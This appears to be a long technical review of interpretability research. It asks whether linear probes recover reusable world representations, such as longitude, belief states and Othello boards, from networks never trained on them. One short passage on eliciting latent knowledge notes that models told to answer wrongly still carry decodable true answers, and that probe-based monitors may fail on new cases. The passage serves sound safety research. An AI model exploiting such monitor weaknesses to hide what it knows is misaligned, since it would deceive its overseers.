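# Whether probes can recover reusable internal representations that training never targeted

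## What it means for a representation to be recoverable and reusable

Probing tests which facts about the world a simple calculation can recover from the internal activations of a trained neural network. For example, probes can recover the rough positions of tens of thousands of places from a language model trained only to continue text. Researchers disagree about what such a result shows. The network may use the information, or the information may be a by-product that has no effect. Even if the network uses it for one purpose, it may be unable to use it for another.

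### Activations, losses and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the resulting list on. The numbers at one layer for one input are called activations, and researchers treat them as a single vector. In Llama-2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, that vector has 5,120 entries. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes how language models compute a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, then use the last layer's vector for the last token to assign a probability to each token that could come next.

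Training sets the weights in those sums by changing them in small steps that lower the training loss, a number that is high when the output is bad by some fixed standard. For a language model, the standard is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Nothing in that loss refers to longitude or to the middle layers.

A probe is a second, much smaller model. The researcher freezes the network, runs many inputs through it, and saves the activations at one layer. She pairs each activation vector with the value of some variable from an outside source, such as a city's longitude from an atlas. She then fits the probe to predict the variable from the vector and tests it on held-out inputs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on intermediate layers to see what information each layer made available.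 Neuroscientists had already done much the same with brain scans. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that artificial networks have a great advantage here because the experimenter has the exact value of every activation, whereas a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted theirs by ridge regression. With the activations for n place names stacked as the rows of a matrix A, and the true coordinates in Y, the weights are

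Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

which is the W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit accidents of the sample.

For a categorical variable, the score is accuracy, the share of cases the probe gets right. Accuracy means little without a baseline. In one experiment that Andreas describes, a language model read instructions for pouring and mixing the contents of beakers, and a probe recovered those contents from the model's activations about 75% of the time. Assuming that no beaker ever changed gave 63%. For a continuous variable, the score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

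### How training can miss a variable

"Training never targeted it" covers very different cases. In some, nobody labelled the variable, but the task nearly requires it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on seven types of question about 5,075 real cities, including questions about distances and angles. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary number. The networks never saw coordinates, but every answer is a function of them. A linear probe could decode the coordinates from most of the networks that learned a single task. Park grants that one might have expected this, which seems right. Othello-GPT is a similar case, since it was trained on lists of moves whose legality depends on a board it never saw. Such cases still leave the form of the representation to be explained, in particular why a simple weighted sum is enough to recover the variable.

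A variable can also be present in the input without being needed for the task. A network that classifies handwritten digits might carry stroke thickness through several layers simply because nothing removed it. Finding stroke thickness in the activations reveals nothing new if a linear probe can recover it just as well from the raw pixels. If the probe recovers it less accurately from the pixels, the network has made it easier to decode linearly, which would be puzzling because the loss gives no obvious reason for it.

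A positive probing result is surprising when the variable is needed for a task that did not exist during training. Training responds only to the loss on the training tasks, so it does not favour storing coordinates in a form that a later task can use, unless that form is also the easiest to learn.

Longitude in an ordinary language model falls between these cases. Encyclopedia articles print coordinates, so the next token is occasionally a longitude. Predicting most sentences about a city requires its country, language or climate instead. Longitude is therefore not a clean example, but it is a good one to follow because several groups have measured it.

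### From decodable to used to reusable

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, supply the definitions behind the three rungs of decodable, used and reusable. A representation is deployable, or used, for a context if it plays a causal role in the network's response to that context. Otherwise it is inert for that context, even if a probe can decode it. It is flexibly deployable, or reusable, if it is deployable for contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Because the definitions are relative to a context, the same activations can be used for one prompt and inert for the next. Lepori and colleagues were describing structure that a model learns from a prompt, but the definitions apply equally well to structure learned in training.

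Longitude counts as **decodable**, the first level, only if a probe can predict it for places outside the fitting set. Gurnee and Tegmark saved the activation vector at the last token of each of 39,585 place names. Linear probes on these vectors predicted world coordinates with an R² of 0.88 in the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 in the largest. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network raised the R² for the largest model only to 0.93.

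Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the geography could come from the probe itself. If the network has a separate feature for membership of each country, a probe can add these up, weighting each by the country's longitude. They tested this by withholding one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probe still got the withheld countries' relative positions right, but not their absolute positions. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that a predictor that knows only the true country reaches an R² of 0.97 on longitude, better than any language model in the comparison. Within countries, the east–west order that a probe recovered from Llama-2-7B correlated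 with the truth at only 0.23. It is therefore safe to say that the model's activations reveal roughly which country a place is in, but much less clear whether they hold longitude as a continuous quantity.

No probe score can establish that a model uses a representation. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes, which carry no penalty on large weights, decoded their target along directions that failed when the experimenters intervened on them. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran an intervention test for longitude. They used 1,000 well-known entities to find the directions in Llama-2-13B's activations that varied most closely with the model's own stated answers. For 100 other entities, they pushed the activations along such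 a direction by varying amounts and recorded the longitude the model then gave. The rank correlation ρ between push and answer would be 1 if every stronger push moved the answer further in the same direction. It was 0.55 for longitude, compared with 0.84 for year of birth.

That is weak evidence of use. The same kind of edit also changed answers about properties it did not target, with an average ρ of 0.58, so an effect of 0.55 could come from a direction that represents something like "larger number" rather than east. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the models have some such shared directions. Gurnee and Tegmark offer different evidence, from ordinary text. When they set one location-sensitive neuron to zero, the loss rose most in places such as the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

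A representation of longitude is **reusable** if the network draws on it in a task other than those that produced it. A high score on time differences between cities would not show this, because plenty of text states time zones outright. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight chat models on 320,000 prompts about time and place, covering 289 cities and 37 time zones. The models did better on city names that they found easy to predict, presumably because those names are common in their training data, which is what one would expect from memorised facts. Convincing evidence would need a task whose rule appears in no training text, such as an invented code that depends on how far east a city lies, and an edit to the longitude direction that changes the model's answers accordingly. Without the edit, success could come from memory or some other route.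 If the edit works only on questions about longitude, the evidence does not get beyond the second rung.

Park took a network already trained on all seven geometric tasks, taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic through one task, and tested it on those cities in the others. Learning the cities through angles carried over substantially to the other tasks, while learning them through distances did not carry over at all. The network's activations had contained a recognisable world map before the cities were added, so the map did not guarantee that a new city learned in one task would be available in the rest.

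### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, put the two lower rungs into mathematical form. They cut the network at the layer under study, so that the function f that it computes becomes one function followed by another, f = f₂∘f₁. (The function on the right acts first.) Outside the network is the world W, and some process of observation α turns the world into input. The activations contain a world model M if there are a simple map g from activations to M and a simple map φ from the world to M such that

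φ = g∘f₁∘α.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the longitude example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | cities where they actually lie |
| α | observation | people writing about cities |
| X | input | text with a city's name in it |
| f₁ | first part of the network | the layers up to the one under study |
| Z | activations | the vector at the last token of the name |
| f₂ | rest of the network | the later layers |
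| Y | output | probabilities for the next token |
| g | map from Z to M | the linear probe |
| M | the world model | a scale of longitudes |
| φ | map from W to M | looking the city up in an atlas |

The equation requires two ways of getting from the world to M to give the same result. For Lagos, the first is to look the city up in an atlas, and the second is to run text containing the name "Lagos" halfway through the network and apply the probe. In practice the results agree only approximately, and how close they must be depends on the case.

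Without the simplicity requirement, any model would satisfy the definition. We could choose any function as g, call its set of outputs M, and define φ as g∘f₁∘α. The equation would then hold, but we would learn nothing from it. A powerful g is also a problem because, as Andreas points out, a deep network used as the probe could learn to interpret the text by itself, so its success would not show that the language model had done so. The map φ needs a similar restriction, which is harder to state because the world can rarely be described by a formula. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can reasonably understand, such as a judgement that a human labeller could make.

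A simple g can miss some of what a representation encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. The longitudes 179° east and 179° west are neighbours, but any probe that predicts longitude as a single number has to put them at opposite ends of its scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that a model's vectors may capture the circular structure of longitude.

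Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. One is that the world model is *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function h computes it directly from the input (h = g∘f₁). Li and colleagues name geography as a doubtful case, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world. Barenholtz measured how accurate this map is using GloVe and Word2Vec, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words found near it. Linear probes for longitude reached an R² of 0.53 on GloVe and 0.57 on Word2Vec, against 0.88 on Llama-2-7B for the same places. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries did better, reaching 0.79 against Llama's 0.90.

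How much the layers add to the network's input is a separate question from how much of the signal was already available in the training corpus. The input is a name, and averaging Llama-2-7B's input vectors over the name's tokens gives only 0.60 for longitude. The layers therefore add a good deal, and longitude looks learned under a literal reading of the definition. But methods that do not process context at all could already get much of the signal from the corpus.

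A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output, meaning that no simple h satisfies h∘f₂ = g. A network that classifies reviews by sentiment has to represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent. (Other writers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) Longitude is again a borderline case. After a city's name, a language model may well give a high probability to the country's name, and a weighted sum of such probabilities would estimate longitude fairly well. Park's networks are a clearer example of emergence, since the distance between two cities does not determine the position of either.

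Neither condition requires that f₂ use M. M could be decodable from one part of the activations while the later layers use only the other part. The world model must therefore also be *causal*, meaning that some function φ₂ predicts an aspect A of the output from M, so that h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g, where h now picks out A, and A must vary. The standard example is a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked the sentiment of the text, and fixing it at one made the network write positive continuations, while fixing it at zero produced negative ones. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if M determines the whole output, and they doubt that anyone will find one in a system like ChatGPT. They also recommend checking the equation on activations that no real input produces, as an intervention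 does.

Reuse is missing from this list. The closest item is the *local* world model, which holds for only some states of the world, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best. They also define "world model" differently from Lepori and colleagues. Their basic definition includes a world model that is present in the activations but that the network never uses, whereas Lepori and colleagues don't count an unused representation as a world model. Most of this disagreement disappears if "world representation" means only that a simple map recovers the variables, and one says separately whether and where the network uses them.

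### What "sparse" can mean

The several meanings of "sparse" complicate claims that a network stores few features. The word can mean that few features are active at once. A network may store many thousands of features but need only a small fraction of them for any one token. Sparse autoencoders rely on this, rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. How much they help with decoding is uncertain, since *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which their features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

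It can also mean that each variable takes up few dimensions. Heinzerling and Inui found that two to six dimensions, out of thousands, held about 95% of what their probes could extract about a numeric property. They caution that activations may effectively vary along far fewer directions than their nominal number, with estimates of 10 to 70 for some language models. At the low end of that range, six dimensions would be a large share of the total.

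Or it can mean that few variables depend directly on one another. Moving a city east should change its local time but not its elevation. If a network's representations had this structure, someone could change one fact and get the right consequences without altering unrelated facts. The side effects of edits offer initial but ambiguous evidence of this structure. When Heinzerling and Inui edited representations along a birth-year direction, the stated year of death also changed (ρ = 0.68), and some of that change is correct because human lifespans are limited.

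None of these properties implies another. For example, a network could represent longitude along a single direction even if hundreds of its features are active for every token and shifting that direction also changes its output for population.

### Why the question matters

Safety researchers hope to use a model's activations to find information that its answers may not reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which models are instructed to answer factual questions wrongly and linear probes can still decode what they are about to answer. A monitor can use a direction that has no causal effect on the model's output as long as the correlation holds, but it may not hold in new cases, which are the ones that worry people. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports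 that directions separating right from wrong answers on different tasks can be nearly orthogonal. The scientific question is whether training on one narrow objective produces a general representation of the processes behind the data, or separate heuristics that a probe can combine into something that looks like one.

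## Mathematical arguments for and against reusable world representations

Some theorems address what a network must store, independently of probe results. If every learner that reaches a low enough loss must track a variable, finding that variable in the activations is unsurprising. But most of these theorems concern ideal learners, and they tend to show only that the information is present somewhere. A network could store it in a form that simple probes can't recover and that isn't reusable for new tasks.

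### Prediction and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens cannot know the current state, but she can give each state a probability. That list of probabilities, η, is her belief state. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

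η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. These are its probabilities for emitting A:

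| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer with no information starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When A arrives, she adds up each column and divides by three, which gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). She then divides by the sum of these numbers, 1/3, which is the probability of A, to get a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the belief moves to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B comes first and A second, the belief is about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the tokens matters as well as their counts. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

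Shai and colleagues had reason to expect this fractal in a network's activations because two beliefs can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones, so a predictor that merges them will predict later tokens less well. A recurrent network carries forward only its internal state, and an older theorem shows that, to predict each next token as well as possible, this state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future. The claim was still a hypothesis for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step and could in principle rebuild the belief when it needed it.

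They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations in each, on Mess3 sequences. A linear regression from the last layer's activations to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is an easy case, however, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief. A network that gets those probabilities right must have the belief in its activations in some form. The same paper's second process is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a bit that records whether they differ, and starts again. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which have identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs followed distances between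 the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95) more closely than they followed distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. No single layer contained the whole geometry, though, and the regression recovered it only from all the layers together.

The theory does not explain why the representation is linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linearity is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks. They also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which would require an intervention.

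Belief states also differ from facts about the world. A belief state covers only what affects future tokens, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token stream. The theory uses the smallest of these models, whose states need not correspond to anything physical.

### Many tasks and shared latent variables

Suppose we toss two fair coins, and a network receives as input whether they match and how the second one landed. With heads as +1 and tails as −1, the latent variables are the coins z₁ and z₂, and the inputs are x₁ = z₁z₂ and x₂ = z₂. The inputs are also independent fair bits, so the data cannot show that the coins are the latent variables. This is a small case of the known result that data alone cannot identify the latent variables that generated it.

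Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, avoid the problem by adding a preference for simple functions. Any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits, and its degree is the number of bits in its longest product. They assume the network learns the solution whose stages have the lowest total degree.

Suppose each task is to compute the payoff of a bet, az₁ + bz₂, where a is not zero. In terms of the inputs, the payoff is ax₁x₂ + bx₂, which has degree 2. The network could instead recover both coins first, z₁ = x₁x₂ (degree 2) and z₂ = x₂ (degree 1), and then compute the payoff from them (degree 1). For a single bet, the total degree is 2 if the network computes the payoff directly from the inputs and 4 if it recovers the coins first. For n different bets, the totals are 2n and n + 3, because the network needs to recover the coins only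 once. Recovering the coins first therefore has the lower total when there are four or more bets.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. For one task, going through the latent variables never costs less than the direct solution. For many tasks, the shared representation wins once the savings summed over tasks exceed d², where d is the number of latent variables. (With two coins that guarantees a win from the fifth bet, so the bound is slightly loose.)

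A shared representation need not consist of the true latent variables. Tasks sampled uniformly from all possible functions would not favor those variables, because every representation makes some tasks easy and others hard, and the average difficulty is the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore give extra weight to tasks that have low degree in the true latent variables. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the representation that makes the weighted tasks easiest on average recovers the true variables exactly, except possibly for their order and signs.

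This theorem comes closest to proving that training can recover variables it never targeted, but the variables it recovers are whichever ones make the tasks simple. If the bets had been on the match and the second coin, the network would not have needed to compute the first coin. The theorem also requires some tasks of degree one, in which latent variables appear directly in the output, so training does occasionally target those variables. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks can be exponentially rare when there are many latent variables, and conjecture that the theorem often holds without these tasks.

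The result also depends on the architecture, because degree measures complexity in products of bits, and other operations may be easy for a real network. An architecture that could multiply two bits as easily as it reads one would gain nothing from storing the first coin. Zhang and colleagues prove that the latent variables can still be recovered after a change of building blocks that preserves degree, but that some other changes leave them scrambled. To test the idea, they trained networks to fit polynomials. Standard networks, built from units that set negative values to zero, fitted the curves well inside the training range but badly outside it. Replacing half of these units with ones that either square their input or pass it through unchanged greatly improved the fit outside that range. A transformer with a similar change also predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects better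 than a standard one at unseen speeds and sizes, although both had almost no training error.

Another of their theorems concerns the reuse of recovered latent variables on new tasks. It assumes that training shows only cases in which few latent variables equal −1, while testing covers all cases. For certain new tasks, a solution that uses the recovered latent variables then makes no error, while every lowest-degree direct solution makes a large one. This holds only if the latent variables greatly simplify the new task. For example, recovering the objects in a photograph would help with questions about its content, but might make it harder to predict the brightness of one pixel.

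### Whether different networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broader and looser claim that networks with different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. Part of their case is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that deep networks favour simple fits.

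The argument that more tasks leave fewer suitable representations is only weak support for the claim that they leave just one. Any reversible transformation of a good representation contains the same information, so infinitely many candidates remain, however many tasks are added, unless something penalises the complicated ones. The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) ties convergence to tasks that together span the latent variables, so a thousand tasks about latitude alone would not push a model to represent longitude.

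Huh and colleagues prove convergence in an idealised world, for networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best such network, the inner product of two activation vectors equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two observations occur together and how often they would by chance. If each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world and each event to one observation, that ratio is the same for photographs as for sentences, so the best networks trained on either have the same inner products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary captions break this condition because they omit most of what is in the picture. They found that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models.

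*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) measures agreement between two models by the average share of nearest neighbours they have in common. Agreement rose with the models' ability, but between language and vision models it reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak. Similarity scores can also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures of the overall layout but remained in measures of which items are neighbours. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Models could agree that Lagos belongs near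 Accra without sharing an axis for longitude, so this kind of convergence is better evidence for a common set of categories than for a common map.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the shared features to be few as well. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) observes that distant parts of the world usually depend on a system only through a short summary of it. For example, a gas affects a larger machine through its temperature, pressure and volume, and hardly at all through the position of each molecule. He proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

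The first half of this is plausible for much of physics. The second half requires the summaries to be unique as well as useful. A reader made this distinction in a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, citing rival scientific theories of the same phenomenon. Agreement between current models is poor evidence of uniqueness, since they learn from human-made text and photographs and could have picked up the same concepts from us.

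### Competence and transition models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, infer what an agent must have learned from what it can do. Their environment has finitely many states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. They assume that the agent fully observes the state and has at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions, and that the probabilities never change. The agent is a fixed rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

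If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For small δ and large n, they give the error as scaling with O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose one option is to land in s′ at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is to land there more than k times. A good agent pursues the more likely option, so the value of k at which its choice switches reveals the probability of landing in s′ on each attempt.

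With δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound on the error is 0.1 for a transition of probability 0.5. For a transition of probability 0.01, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so even an agent this good could be ignorant of rare events. At n = 1, the bound places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound is possible for agents whose goals must be met by the next action, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices carry no information about the probabilities.

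They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

Under the theorem, an outsider can extract a world model from the agent's behaviour by giving the agent a long series of well-chosen goals. This procedure is much more elaborate than taking a weighted sum of activations, so the theorem gives no assurance that a linear probe would succeed. Richens and colleagues also say that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. They point out that the proof needs competence at only n simple goals, and that the knowledge this implies would be enough, in principle, for any goal. An agent might still be unable to apply that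 knowledge to a particular goal.

### Linear readouts

None of this explains why linear probes in particular work so well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* traces their success to the transformer's architecture. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The network reads this vector through a fixed matrix both in the last step, which produces a score for every token, and in the part of attention that copies information between positions. If a fixed weighted sum w·h of the vector h gives the value of some feature in every context, then two contexts with the same value must give the same sum, so their vectors can differ only at right angles to w. The information about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that does not depend on context.

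The theorem's premise almost contains its conclusion. The theorem applies only to features that a linear readout can recover in every context, so it cannot explain why longitude, or anything else, would be recoverable in this way.

The paper's second argument is more about reuse. A vocabulary contains far more tokens than the vector has entries, so the tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. If tokens share attributes and only a few attributes matter in any one context, it is efficient to give each attribute one direction and represent tokens as combinations of those directions. Results from Llama-3-8B give this some support. Directions taken from the names of five countries correctly classified 83% of descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", though this figure is for the best of the model's many attention heads and so somewhat overstates how well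 the directions work.

The paper also reports an experiment without a linear readout, in which a small transformer learned division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of the usual last step. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The probe did far better than chance (about 1%), but the gap shows that a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly available. In some training runs the network learned a circular arrangement of the numbers anyway, and the probe succeeded in those runs. Probing for something other than the answer would have been more informative, since a standard transformer has to make its answer linearly readable but need not do so for a variable such as longitude.

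### Learning only what the loss rewards

The opposing view is that a learner needs to model only what its loss rewards. Richens and colleagues trace a strong form of this view to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. The theorems supporting reusable representations are consistent with a milder form, because the low-degree bias favours the direct solution when there is only one task, and an agent needs no transition model when its goals end at the next action. Huh and colleagues also accept that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that are detached from reality.

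In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training often produces what they call fractured entangled representations. A network with such a representation handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, each for its own range of cases, and these mechanisms also interfere with concepts that should be independent. Their example of fracture is a network that counts bricks and apples with separate mechanisms, so getting better at counting one would not help it count the other.

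Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture, and recording one neuron across all the pixels gives an image of what that neuron computes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred these networks by choosing pictures they liked, and the site mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. One lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into ordinary layers, gave a copy of the architecture new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two outputs look identical.

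The bred network and its trained copy are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while the same kind of change in the copy distorted the picture.

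Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy contained the same features in different directions, which a linear probe would detect but neuron-by-neuron images would not show. They looked at the directions along which the activations varied most and moved the weights in random directions. The copy still broke up, while the bred skull kept changing in meaningful ways.

The comparison shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal representations, but not that large language models are fractured too. The copy had to learn only one picture, and a direct, patchwork solution is easiest in that case. The bred skull descended from a long line of different pictures, each chosen because someone liked it, so its ancestors had been selected for changing in ways that people found meaningful. This history resembles training on many tasks more than training on one.

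Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs of fractured representations can fade in larger models, but reply that fractures may remain even when behaviour is flawless. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether they do, and neither can a probe, because it could combine the fragments into what looks like a single concept. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues, in causal terms, that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention.

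### Which premises hold for language models

| Premise | Argument that needs it | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden Markov model generates the data | Shai and colleagues | Yes, if it may have infinitely many states and change over time |
| The network predicts as well as possible | Shai and colleagues | No |
| Training covers many tasks | Zhang and colleagues; Huh and colleagues | Roughly, since different texts pose different problems |
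| The input determines the latent variables | Zhang and colleagues; Huh and colleagues | No, because text omits most of the world |
| The network favours low-degree solutions | Zhang and colleagues | Several kinds of network do on strings of bits; uncertain at scale |
| The agent achieves long goals in a world it fully observes | Richens and colleagues | Not for a text predictor; partly for agents built on one |
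| A fixed matrix reads the feature in every context | *Why Linear Interpretability Works* | For the scores of output tokens; unknown for most other features |

The main obstacle to extending the belief-state result is the number of states. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states. They point out that even a realistic board game would have more states than a transformer has activation dimensions, so the network could hold only a compressed belief. Their theory does not yet predict what the compression would keep. A network could drop a variable such as longitude with little loss of predictive accuracy, because longitude seldom affects the next token.

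The theorem about agents fits a plain language model badly. The model already outputs transition probabilities, but they are probabilities of text, so getting from them to a model of the world requires a further argument. Systems that write software or operate a computer over many steps come closer to meeting the theorem's premise, although they rarely observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case of partial observation.

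The many-task argument seems the most relevant to language models, because arithmetic helps predict some text and geography helps predict other text. It explains why a network might form a shared representation while training on many tasks together, but it doesn't cover an already trained network that learns a new fact through only one task, as Park's network did with invented cities.

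## What probes find in board games, text models and game simulators

Small artificial worlds give the cleanest probing results, because the experimenter can compute the true state after every step and compare it with the probe's output. The best-known example is Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but computing the board requires working out which discs each move flips.

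### Othello-GPT and the choice of variable

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, with 512 activations per layer, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc (the other four start full). The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

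They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while a probe with one hidden layer of nonlinear units got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on a network with random weights, so the probe's own computation could not explain its accuracy on the trained network. On a network trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the error was 9.4%. These results suggested that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

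Guessing "empty" every time gets 47% of squares wrong. A probe that could tell full squares from empty ones, but guessed the colours at random, would get about half as many wrong, or 24%. The linear probes on the main network did only slightly better, at 20%, so they had learned little beyond which squares were full. That can be worked out by checking which squares appear in the list of moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the missing colours by changing the labels. The network predicts moves for both sides, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the side about to move and "yours" ("theirs" below) if it belonged to the other side. A short game shows how these labels differ from black and white. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and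 turns it black. White then plays E6, turning E5 white, and Black plays F4, turning E4 black.

| Position | Disc on D5 | Side to move | New label for D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | Black | theirs |
| After C5 | black | White | theirs |
| After E6 | black | Black | mine |
| After F4 | black | White | theirs |

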